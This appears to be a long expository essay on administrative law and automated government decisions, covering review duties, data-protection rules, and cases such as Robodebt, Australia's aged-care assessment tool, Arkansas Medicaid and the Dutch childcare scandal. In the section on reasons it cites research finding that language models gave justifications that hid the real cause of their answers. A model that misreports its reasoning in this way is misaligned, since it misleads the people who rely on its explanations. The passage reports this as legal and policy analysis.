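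Section 24 of the same Act partly makes up for this by requiring an authority that uses automation to consider significant facts that a person raises and that the automatic procedure would not have found. Mrs Novak's claim would come under Germany's separate code for social benefits, which has the same safeguard and permits full automation unless something about the case calls for an official. Both provisions help a claimant who sleeps in an armchair only if she mentions it.

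### Weighing what is relevant

A statute's wording and purpose determine which matters are relevant. The doctor's letter is relevant to whether Mrs Novak manages safely, but her neighbourhood's reputation is not. A program with no field for dizzy spells therefore leaves out something the authority has to consider. Statistical scores can also rely on things the authority has to ignore, because a fact can predict an outcome without being a lawful reason for it. If claimants from one postcode have usually lost, including postcodes may make a model better at predicting decisions but its use less lawful.

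Software has an advantage here because an authority can test it by running Mrs Novak's file with and without the doctor's letter and seeing whether the result changes. It cannot do that with one official, who would remember the first version. A language model's answers may vary even when the file is the same, so each version would need many runs. A changed result does not show that the letter had the right weight, but courts mostly leave weight to whoever decides.

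An authority must also find out enough to decide properly. English lawyers call this the *Tameside* duty, after a 1976 case explained in Huq (2026), *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education minister ordered it not to because teachers were threatening not to help select the pupils. The minister lost because he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection without them. Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. Such challenges are hard to win, because a claimant must show that no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries were enough.

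The Court of Appeal enforced a similar duty in *Bridges* (2020), one of the cases in Sales's lecture. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition on the public. The court held that the force had breached its statutory equality duty by failing to satisfy itself that the software had no unacceptable racial bias. Mr Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased. On Huq's argument, a court could similarly require the Home Office to explain why it thought it was enough to check so few of its summaries of asylum interviews.

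An AI draft can also introduce material that a decision-maker should never consider. O'Connor (2026), a Greens politician in Tasmania, says in the statement *Need For Transparent, Effective Guardrails to Ensure Justice is Not Denied* that the state's Parole Board used fake AI-generated case law when it set parole conditions. Officials can catch an invented case by looking it up.

### Hearing the person

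In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock agents in Kansas City challenged the maximum fees that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for them. They alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on what his staff told him. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". He allowed subordinates to take, sift and analyse the evidence, but required the officer who made the decision to consider and appraise it himself.

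Australian judges reached a similar conclusion in *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a dispute about a development on land that Aboriginal women held sacred. A statute required the minister to consider people's representations, but he relied on a summary. As Pasquale recounts, Justice Susan Kiefel held that this was not enough, because he was considering "someone else's view of them". His staff could help him understand the material, but he had to know what it said. Pasquale thinks it would be excessive to make a minister read every page of a very large file, and mentions *Carrascalao*, a 2017 case with over 700 pages of submissions. The minister in that case, who had spent at most 43 minutes on two men's cases, also lost.

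Five minutes for a ruling in Nevada looks even worse, but much depends on whether the referee who signs it also conducted the hearing. One who did has already heard the claimant and may need only a few minutes to check a draft against her notes. A different referee would have to rely on the papers. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so an hour's hearing produces about 9,000 words, which take 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In five minutes, that referee could read about a seventh of the transcript and none of the other evidence. Federal law requires states to offer people refused unemployment benefits a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal, and a claimant whose case was decided this way could argue that he had not had one.

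He would find it hard to prove, because courts do not normally probe an official's mental processes. When the *Morgan* dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the Court said that lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary about how he had studied the record. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI* describes a similar difficulty for Canadians who try to show that a tribunal handed its authority to a machine. Administrative Law Matters discusses checking whether a decision-maker made the decision at all by examining the prompts that person typed into a model. A log of which documents the referee opened, and for how long, would also be useful evidence, and a court could consult it without questioning her.

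If the law makes an officer responsible for the decision, a program's review of the evidence does not satisfy *Morgan*, even though the program can process all 9,000 words and may miss less than a hurried minister would. If a statute makes the computer the decider, no officer has to appraise the evidence, and legislatures differ on what the claimant should get instead. German law lets authorities skip the usual hearing before issuing automated decisions. British law now requires that people have a chance to make representations about many decisions that software makes alone.

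### Giving the actual reasons

If the authority refuses Mrs Novak's claim, she can see from its reasons what to dispute, and a court can check them. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave. They can also reject grounds that were not the real ones. The government wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census and said this would help it enforce voting rights. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found this explanation contrived and sent the matter back.

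Coded rules can meet the duty to give reasons better than most officials can, because the rule the program applied is the actual reason for refusing the claim. Statistical scores are harder to explain. In the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, the officials who reviewed flagged claims had no information about why the system had given a family a high score, according to Cofone's *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* (2026). Cofone argues that courts and agencies that use AI must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions, and that AI sometimes makes this harder. An official who knows only that a score is high cannot defend a refusal or give the family reasons to respond to, even if the score is accurate.

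In Canada, administrative decisions must be justified by reasons that the affected person can understand. *Vavilov and Generative AI* describes experiments in which language models wrote persuasive, legally grounded reasons from the parties' submissions, which challenges the assumption in earlier scholarship that AI could not provide such reasons. But even a persuasive reason may have had nothing to do with the model's decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions for which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified their answers without mentioning the pattern. Newer models may explain their answers more accurately, and people also rationalise their decisions.

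In Nevada, a ruling is supposed to give the referee's own reasons. Suppose she thinks a claimant should lose because she did not believe his account of why he left his job, but the language model's draft gives a missed deadline as the reason. If she signs it unchanged, the ruling will misstate her reason, and he will prepare his court case against the wrong point. If she checks each finding against the evidence and agrees with it, the reasons become hers, much as a judge can adopt a clerk's draft. Pasquale rejects the comparison with a clerk, because a clerk reasons about the world and a language model predicts words. That objection is about how the draft was produced, and the referee's own checking could make up for that, although five minutes is probably too little time to do it.

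Experts whom Pasquale cites fear that a Nevada court could not correct a ruling that a referee had rubber-stamped, because the court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's. A made-up fact in the tool's output should still fail on appeal, because nothing in the record supports it, but a wrong conclusion about whether a witness was truthful would probably stand. Courts defer to referees on credibility because the referee heard the witness and weighed the testimony. If the referee merely signed off on the tool's assessment, the court would be deferring to a judgement that no official had made.

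### When advice counts as the decision

Data protection law deals with the same problem by regulating decisions according to how automated they are. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and national laws that include suitable safeguards. On a literal reading, an agency could avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the software recommended.

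In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. If the Court had agreed, the applicant would have had no protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to. In a second credit case in 2025, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court held that people may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not an adequate explanation.

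Since leaving the EU, Britain has replaced its version of Article 22 with articles 22A to 22D, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Sales explains that the general prohibition now covers only sensitive data, such as medical records. For other personal data, an organisation may let software make significant decisions if it informs people, lets them make representations and contest the result, and gives them access to a human being. According to Huq, these safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026 but do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced them. If a program alone decided Mrs Novak's claim, the stricter rules would still apply, because her doctor's letter is medical data.

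Suppose instead that an official reads her whole file, thinks about it, and then follows the software's score, as she does in nearly every case. Under *SCHUFA*, the score may count as the decision, because the outcome depends so heavily on it. Under the British Act, the official has probably been meaningfully involved, so the safeguards would not apply. The two systems are more likely to give the same result when an official signs without reading the file.

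The EU's AI Act adds requirements for the systems themselves. It classes AI that helps decide who gets public benefits as high-risk. Developers of such systems must guard against biased data and make the output understandable to the agencies that use it, and people must be able to oversee the system. These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article of July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefits systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so the Act will not cover the kind of software that handles most automated claims at Services Australia.

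In the United States, the main guidance on AI for federal agencies is a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It sets special requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or access to services. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, keep human oversight and, where appropriate, offer people a human review. Agencies had a year to comply, and their senior AI officials can grant waivers. The memorandum gives claimants no right to sue and does not cover state agencies such as Nevada's.

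### Whether the existing principles are enough

Lord Sales argues that no single mechanism is sufficient, and that judicial review will fill many of the gaps in countries without a comprehensive AI law. He is fairly hopeful about judicial review because English judges built the law around individual officials and later adapted it to large bureaucracies. He also thinks a judgment shapes what other authorities do, because their lawyers read it.

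Besides *Bridges*, his main example is *Johnson* (2020), about Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes. The regulations counted wages in the monthly assessment period in which they arrived. If a payday fell on a weekend, the employer might pay early, putting two months' wages in one period and sharply reducing the benefit. The government defended the rule as necessary for automating millions of awards, but the Court of Appeal held that it was irrational.

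Both cases support Sales on one type of fault, a feature of the system that affected many people. Lawyers could identify the feature, and a court could condemn it in a single ruling. An official who signs recommendations without thinking is harder to catch, because each claimant has to prove what happened in her own case. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* identifies principles that might apply to an official who trusts a computer too much, but notes that the courts had not yet used them in practice.

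Lawyers also disagree about how closely judges should review decisions made with AI. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that the ordinary test of rationality is demanding enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the ordinary test can already adapt, because the more an authority relies on a tool, the less rational it is to know nothing about the tool's reliability. The two approaches would often lead to the same result, but Craig's gives a claimant a better chance when the authority has investigated the tool's reliability poorly.

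Anca-Monica Ardeleanu raises a more basic objection in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Ardeleanu on Algorithmic Administrative Authority* (2026). European administrative law assumes that officials make decisions. Ardeleanu considers this assumption increasingly hard to sustain, but an algorithm has no legal standing and cannot hold authority. The British and Australian social security statutes partly answer this objection by letting a program decide while an office-holder remains responsible. They do not specify what the office-holder must understand about the program.

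Paul Daly is more optimistic, at least about administrative tribunals, which hear appeals from agencies' decisions. In Administrative Law Matters' *New Paper*, he suggests that tribunals may be an especially good place to experiment with AI, though he has reservations about using it in the daily work of government. Tribunals may also need the help, because language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies (Boughey, 2026, *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). If judges are to fill the gaps in the statutes, they will have less time to do it in each case.

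Mrs Novak would also need to know about the machine's part in her refusal before she could challenge it. If an official signs the refusal after reading a machine's recommendation, the British duty to tell people about automated decisions does not apply, and the letter may look the same as one the official wrote unaided.

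## Benefit programmes that replaced officials' judgement with a formula

Since 1 November 2025, a computer program called the Integrated Assessment Tool has set how much home care the Australian government funds for each older person, and the assessor who interviews them cannot change the result. Australia's earlier Robodebt scheme and programmes in Arkansas, the Netherlands and South Africa also relied on fixed rules, and all four did serious harm. Because their faults differed, giving officials more discretion would have prevented some of the harm but not all.

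### How the Integrated Assessment Tool sets a level

An assessor interviews the older person, which can take three hours in a complex case. About 24% of assessments take place by telephone. The assessor chooses answers from lists. If those answers point to a particular problem, the assessor also completes one or more of 11 standard clinical questionnaires on matters such as mobility, memory and depression. One algorithm turns the answers into one of eight funding levels, worth from about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year when the programme began. Another sets the person's priority in the queue for funding. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the classification algorithm as rules-based, so the same answers should always produce the same level. An assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to decide, then approves the level.

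Assessors can also type notes, but the algorithm does not use them. If Mrs Novak's assessor noted that she gets dizzy while dressing, and no listed answer covered this, the note could affect her support plan but not her funding or her place in the queue.

*What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?*, in The Medical Republic, reports that Senator David Pocock asked officials in April 2026 what the delegate was for. They said that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly, and that the assessor's own decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers represent the person accurately. This is close to what Meehl recommended, since people collect and rate the evidence and a formula combines it. But Meehl also thought that a fact like a broken leg should sometimes override the formula, and the Australian rules did not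 allow for this.

Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe the few overrides that remained. Staff could still use an override to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care. The department told them not to use one to change someone's level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. Because the law prescribes the method, a delegate who follows it does not unlawfully fetter her discretion.

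### The case for removing the override

The government decided to remove the override while preparing its 2024–25 budget. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the Senate hearing that under the old system people with similar needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of home-care packages at the highest of the four old levels, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. Pugh also said that recipients had accumulated A$4 billion in unspent funds, which he took as a sign that some had been getting more than they needed.

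The regional gap is the better evidence, because only a very large difference in need would explain it. Some regions do have older and sicker populations, and claimants were not assigned to regions at random. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people may have been saving it for an emergency or been unable to find a carer.

Limited funds strengthen the department's case. Suppose assessors used an override to give 50 of every 1,000 people an extra A$10,000 a year. That A$500,000 could instead give 20 people on the waiting list A$25,000 each. The override would be fair only if the 50 needed the money more than the 20 did, and an assessor visiting one person at home cannot compare the two groups. She is also likely to feel more sympathy for the person in front of her than for people on the waiting list.

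This argument assumes that the formula ranks people's needs reasonably well. The studies in which formulas matched or beat clinicians compared both with what later happened. An expert complained in Aged Care Insite that no study has examined how well the tool's results predict which services people later use or how they fare. The same article argues that each of the 11 questionnaires has an error rate and that the errors compound. That is less certain, because independent errors partly cancel out when a formula adds scores together, so the lack of a study is the more serious objection.

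The department told assessors that it had built the algorithm on data from over 22,000 assessments. The assessments came from a three-month trial in 2023, and the consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data. It examined whether the data were fit for building a classification, not whether the resulting model worked. Taylor Fry mainly considered a system that would run alongside human funding decisions, and said it was prudent to run such systems for a period without letting them affect funding. The review's scope did not include whether the tool could replace a human decision-maker. Data on incontinence and depression were also limited. Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most 660 people, completed each of these scales, probably because most did not meet the criteria for taking them.

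The department later changed the algorithm based on more than 200,000 further assessments. According to an opposition press release, The Nationals' *Coalition puts the care back into aged care with bill to restore human override in aged care assessments*, officials confirmed that the version now in use never had a live trial. Both statements can be true, because the department could have used data from an earlier version to revise the algorithm without trialling the revised version.

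### Complaints and reviews

By the April hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests for internal review of assessment organisations' decisions. It had finished 181 reviews and changed the decision in 24 (13%). Aged Care Guide later reported that reviewers had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132 (59% of those 224), while 215 requests had been withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing.

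Neither percentage measures how often the tool is wrong. People who ask for a review have more reason than most to think that something went wrong, while many frail people with a bad result never ask. The reviews also cannot show how often correct answers lead to an inappropriate level. Reviewers presumably had to use the same algorithm, in which case most changes came from correcting the answers. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports that in June the government changed how errors in assessments can be corrected. This helps people whose assessor recorded a wrong answer, but not those whose needs the questions fail to capture.

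Motor neurone disease is the standard example of a condition that the boxes on an assessment form may not capture. It can take away a person's ability to move, speak and swallow within months, so an accurate description of what someone can do today may badly understate the help they will need by the time they receive it. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) called for investigators to examine the algorithm itself as well as complaints about it. An assessor who knew the disease could allow for its speed, but an algorithm could do so only if someone had thought to include a question about the diagnosis.

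HelloCare also describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during the ten-month wait that the algorithm had assigned him. His case shows why the priority category can matter as much as the funding level, but it does not show that an assessor would have ranked him higher, or that a package would then have been available.

### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. Its main finding, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), was that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors could not change results even when they judged them clinically inappropriate, and the public could not tell how answers led to results. The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". The department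 had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result. The Ombudsman also found that the department had introduced the tool without a meaningful risk assessment.

The investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. It therefore supports criticism of the safeguards much more than it supports the claim that the tool was "systematically under-assessing" people, which was made in a motion that Aged Care Insite says the Senate backed. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has over 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, but these don't show how common such outcomes are either. Nobody has published the comparison that would settle the question, in which several experienced assessors independently set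 a level for the same people without seeing the tool's result.

Sam Rae, the aged care minister, accepts that the system "is not always getting it right" but says it is fairer, faster and more accurate than the old one. He said the median wait for an assessment was now under a month, compared with as long as ten months before. This compares a typical wait with one of the longest. The audit office put the average wait at 53.5 days in October 2025, excluding hospital assessments, so waits may well have fallen, though by much less than the minister's figures suggest. An override would add time only in the cases where somebody used it, so faster assessments are not an argument against having one.

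### The Senate's bill and the new review route

On 2 July 2026, against the government's wishes, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override (Australian Greens, *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The Greens, the opposition Coalition and Senator Pocock sponsored it. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had under-identified a person's needs or priority. Because assessors could only raise a result, the override would protect people from being refused help they need, but it would also increase costs and bring back some of the variation between assessors that the government wanted to remove. To become law, the bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority.

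The government left human oversight out of its own three-month review of the tool in June. But Rae later promised a new mechanism as the Senate bill passed, according to *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026). A Senate committee has been examining the whole home-care programme since November 2025 and is due to report on 24 November 2026, according to Parliament of Australia's *Support at Home Program* page.

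The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026) describes the resulting mechanism, which Parliament has approved and which starts on 11 January 2027. An assessor can advise that the tool is unsuitable for someone with complex conditions. If a delegate in the department agrees, the person gets what Rae calls "an alternate clinically informed approach". The Ombudsman had recommended a broader power for delegates to substitute their own decision whenever a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The government accepted six of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations but only noted this one. It has also commissioned an independent review of the funding levels and priority categories, due in the first half of 2027.

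The new route should help people with motor neurone disease, because an assessor can name the condition that makes the tool unsuitable. It may do little for the woman who sleeps in her armchair because she can no longer undress. She has no rare disease, and her assessor would object that the result is wrong, not that the tool cannot handle people like her. In practice, the difference between this route and an override will depend on how strictly delegates interpret "complex".

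### Robodebt

Peter Willcocks, a member of a panel that advises the government on aged care, has likened the tool to Robodebt, according to Aged Care Guide. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used Robodebt, as the scheme was popularly known, to pursue supposed overpayments of benefits. In both programmes a formula replaced an official's judgement of the case, but Parliament authorised the aged-care formula, whereas the central calculation in Robodebt was unlawful.

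Australian benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual totals. The scheme often estimated fortnightly income by spreading the annual total evenly across the year. For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 in half a year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then lose her job and lawfully claim benefits for the other half. Dividing A$26,000 by 26 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. A simplified benefit might pay A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100.

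| | Real income per fortnight | Assumed income per fortnight | Benefit actually due | Benefit due on the assumed income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None claimed | None claimed |
| 13 fortnights out of work | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$550 | A$100 |

The scheme would calculate that she had been overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850, when she owed nothing. For part of the scheme's life, the agency also commonly added a 10% recovery fee, which would bring the demand to A$6,435. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight but not for those who move in and out of work, who are the people likely to claim benefits for part of a year.

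Before Robodebt, staff treated mismatches between tax and benefit records as a reason to investigate, and could ask employers for the missing details. The scheme shifted that work to claimants, who received letters with a request to confirm or correct their income, sometimes from years earlier. If they did not supply payslips, the system could use the average and treat the mismatch as proof of a debt.

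The government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that it could not base a debt on averaging alone. According to the Ombudsman's account, reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2021), ministers announced on 29 May 2020 that the government would refund repayments on debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and the agency reduced any such debts still outstanding to zero. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

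A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. It wrote that the automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*). An official of ordinary competence who rang the woman in the example and asked when she had stopped work would have found the mistake quickly.

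Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that ministers approved the following year did not mention the problem. Front-line staff warned their managers that the scheme was raising false debts. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal or change its practice. The lawyers, staff and tribunal member all recognised that something was wrong but lacked the power to stop it, and those with that power did not use it.

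The commission also recommended that agencies tell people in plain language about automated decisions, give them a way to seek review, and publish the business rules and algorithms. It separately recommended a body to monitor and audit such decisions. Three years later, the Ombudsman found that the aged-care department had not complied with either recommendation.

### Arkansas, the Netherlands and South Africa

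Arkansas pays for disabled people's carers through Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Until 2016, nurses assessed each person and set their hours of care using their own judgement. The state then introduced a formula that sorted people into groups according to their answers to a long questionnaire, and each group got a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32, as Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018. A nurse still visited her and filled in the answers, but could not change or explain the result.

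The state defended the formula much as the Australian department had, arguing that nurses had given different hours to people with similar needs. The claimants' lawyers discovered that a contractor had also programmed the formula wrongly, so it did not properly account for cerebral palsy. A federal judge found the letters announcing the cuts inadequate because they did not give a reason. In 2018, a state judge struck down the rule that had introduced the formula because the state had not properly notified the public and invited comments. Arkansas later adopted a different standardised method.

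In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the risk model only helped the tax authority choose which families to investigate. Officials themselves applied the rule that ruined many of those families. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority demanded back the whole year's benefit.

Suppose a family's childcare cost €11,000, of which the benefit covered €10,000 and the parents paid €1,000, but they could prove only €800 of their share. Since they had documented €10,800 of the €11,000, a proportional rule would have let them keep that fraction of the benefit and repay about €182, whereas the tax authority would have demanded the full €10,000.

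Officials and judges had many chances to stop this. A legal adviser at the tax authority warned in 2017 that it had treated one large group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years before deciding in October 2019 that the same legislation allowed proportional repayment. The parliamentary committee report *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020) criticised the legislature, the tax authority and the courts. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

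South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant began in 2020 as an emergency payment during the Covid-19 pandemic and now pays R370 a month to more than 8 million adults with little or no income. People apply online, and software checks their details against government databases and their bank accounts for incoming money. It refuses anyone who appears to have more than R624 a month. An unemployed woman whose sister sends her R700 for a funeral can therefore be refused. Some databases were out of date, so people who had lost a job still appeared to have one. People who appealed could not submit new evidence, and the appeal body used the same kinds of records that had led to the refusal.

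Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the regulations. In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria held that the online-only application, the broad definition of income, the reliance on bank and database checks, and the bar on new evidence were unlawful. It also ordered the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit. The government sought leave to appeal, which ordinarily suspends a South African court's order until the appeal is over.

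### What an official could have prevented

The causes of harm fall into a different pattern in each programme.

| Programme | The rule | The data | What people learned | Who could make an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Assessment Tool | Lawful, but its accuracy is unknown | Some wrong answers; typed notes have no effect | The result, but not how the answers produced it | Nobody, for the level of ongoing home support, until January 2027 |
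| Robodebt | Unlawful | Correct annual income, wrong fortnights | That they might owe money, with little about averaging | Staff who obtained payslips, if anyone asked them to look |
| Arkansas | Improperly adopted and wrongly programmed | Usable answers that the program mishandled | Fewer hours, without a proper reason | Nobody; nurses only recorded answers |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Far harsher than the law required | Small gaps in paperwork | Little about why the authority had picked them | Officials and judges, who thought the law forbade it |
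| South African grant | Income defined too broadly | Out-of-date databases | A refusal with a brief reason | Nobody who could look at new evidence |

The power to override the formula would have helped most in Arkansas. The nurse had met Dobbs, earlier nurses had thought she needed 56 hours, and her condition had not improved, so a sudden loss of 24 hours a week was a strong sign that the formula had failed. If many nurses had overridden it for people with cerebral palsy, the state might also have found the programming mistake without a lawsuit. Letting assessors override the Australian tool might also help, but the gain is less certain because nobody knows how often assessors who disagree with it are right.

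The best remedy for Robodebt was a correct calculation. Australian employers now report pay electronically each time they pay their staff, so a program with those records can work out a benefit fortnight by fortnight more reliably than a clerk with a calculator. An official who had to average income would have sent the same unlawful demand as the computer. A duty to check with the claimant or her employer would have prevented most of the false debts without giving officials any power to depart from the rule.

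Of these cases, the Dutch one most strongly challenges the view that a human decision-maker is enough. Officials read the files, and parents could go to court. The court's change of mind in 2019 shows that the law had always allowed a humane reading, but for years nearly everyone with authority agreed that it did not. Removing the risk model would have spared many families the investigation, but it would not have helped a family that was €200 short of receipts and came to the tax authority's attention in some other way.

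In South Africa, interviewing everybody would be impractical. Spending ten minutes on each of 8 million people would take officials over 1.3 million hours a month, the work of about 9,500 full-time staff, to decide who gets R370. Far fewer officials would be needed to read the bank statements of those who appeal, and they would quickly find the funeral money.

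## Whether people are owed a decision by a human being

An official who reads a bank statement and finds the funeral money is useful because she corrects the software's mistake. Some lawyers and philosophers go further and claim that the state owes people a decision by a human even when a machine would decide just as well. Two invented cases can test this claim. Mr Ellis filed his tax return 12 days late, and the law sets a penalty of £10 a day with no exceptions, so he owes £120. Mrs Novak needs to be safe in the mornings but wants to stay independent, and the safest arrangement would leave her less independent.

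### The better-decision argument

The American legal scholars Aziz Huq and Cary Coglianese doubt that people have a general right to a human decision. As Cox explains, their case starts from the fact that people are involved in every machine's decision, because somebody chose its data, its rules and its threshold. Anyone who demands a human decision must therefore want something more specific, namely that a person judges the individual case after the machine has processed it. From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

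1. If the state owes someone a human decider, the reason must be some value that human deciders serve, such as equal treatment, dignity or the giving of reasons.
2. Each of these values requires a decision to have certain qualities, whoever makes it.
3. A good enough machine could make decisions with those qualities at least as well as an official could.
4. So the state owes people the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

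Defenders support the second and third premises by considering each value in turn. On equal treatment, Huq would correct a biased program rather than hand its decisions to officials, who are often biased too. Some inequalities are also impossible to remove. Suppose 50 of every 100 claimants in one town qualify for care, but only 20 of every 100 in another. In both towns, the authority grants 80% of the claims that qualify, and 80% of its grants are correct. It must then have granted 10 of the 50 unqualified claims in the first town (20%) but only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). As long as the authority grants any claims wrongly, it cannot make all three rates equal across the two towns, whether a program or an official decides the claims.

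On dignity, defenders of automated decisions reply that an official can treat a claimant as a number as easily as a computer can, and that a quick answer may show more respect than a long wait for a cursory human review. On individual attention, Huq gives the example of Catherine Taylor, an American who lost federal housing help because an automated background check wrongly flagged her file. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious employee checked. Huq argues that such reviews bring a short-term gain, whereas correcting the program prevents the same mistake in later cases. That may be true, but correcting the program does not help Taylor unless someone also reopens her case.

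The third premise is about a good enough machine, so the argument does not defend any particular program, and Robodebt would have failed its test. The conclusion looks right for Mr Ellis, but in Mrs Novak's case it is open to Cox's objection that nobody can build the better decider without knowing what "better" means. Huq himself made an exception in 2020 for decisions that involve morally charged judgements, which would presumably cover her claim. Cox replies that this exception rested partly on what machines could not do at the time, and that language models can now at least imitate moral reasoning. Defending the exception now would require a reason that does not depend on the machine's limits.

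### Giving the real reasons

The argument from explanation is an objection to the third premise, that a machine could do as well. On this view, a person deserves the reasons that actually led to the decision, and only a human can give them. Cox calls such an explanation aligned, because the considerations that justify the result also produced it. An official might refuse claimants from one neighbourhood because she distrusts them, but write each time that the claimant seems to manage safely. Each letter may look sound, but nobody could tell from the letters that a claimant with the same needs who lived elsewhere would have got a carer.

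In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher Tasioulas identifies four ways in which explanations can fail if machine-learning systems replace appeal judges. The explanation may be unavailable, because it is a trade secret or because even the engineers cannot work it out. It may be too technical for an ordinary person to follow. It may explain the result without justifying it, as with a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by checking for snow. Finally, the system may produce a proper legal justification that played no part in reaching the result, which Tasioulas compares to fool's gold.

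Cox replies that conscientious human judges do not always give their real reasons either. In her invented case, a driverless car is heading for a crowded junction. Turner, a security researcher, hacks it and steers it into a cyclist, Primo, who sues. Under one theory of the law, Primo should win because nobody may use another person's body as a mere means of saving others. Under the other, the emergency gives Turner a complete defence. The judge thinks each theory has a 50% chance of being correct. Each theory implies that ruling for the other side would be an obvious and serious mistake.

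The judge has no more reason to choose one side than the other, so he can rationally flip a coin. He cannot rationally admit this in the ruling, because a coin toss is no basis for deciding the case under either theory. So he flips the coin, Turner wins, and he writes an opinion about emergencies. Cox argues that the same thing happens with more ordinary tie-breakers, such as asking which side could better afford the loss, and in cases where the judge leans towards one theory.

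This reply works against the claim that human deciders always provide aligned explanations, but it does not show that they fail to do so as often as machines do. An official who is sure what the statute means, and grants a claim for that reason, can say so. The law can also make honesty easier. If the home-care statute required officials to resolve doubts about its meaning in the claimant's favour, an undecided official could grant Mrs Novak's claim and give the real reason.

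Mr Ellis would get an aligned explanation from a program of coded rules, because multiplying 12 by £10 both produced the penalty and justifies it. Mrs Novak faces a greater risk from a machine that produces persuasive reasons unconnected to its result. But the remedy is to test whether the reasons are real, and a machine that reliably passed such tests would have met the objection. The argument from explanation therefore supports a human decider only while machines are worse than officials at giving the real reasons for their decisions.

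### Standing in the claimant's place

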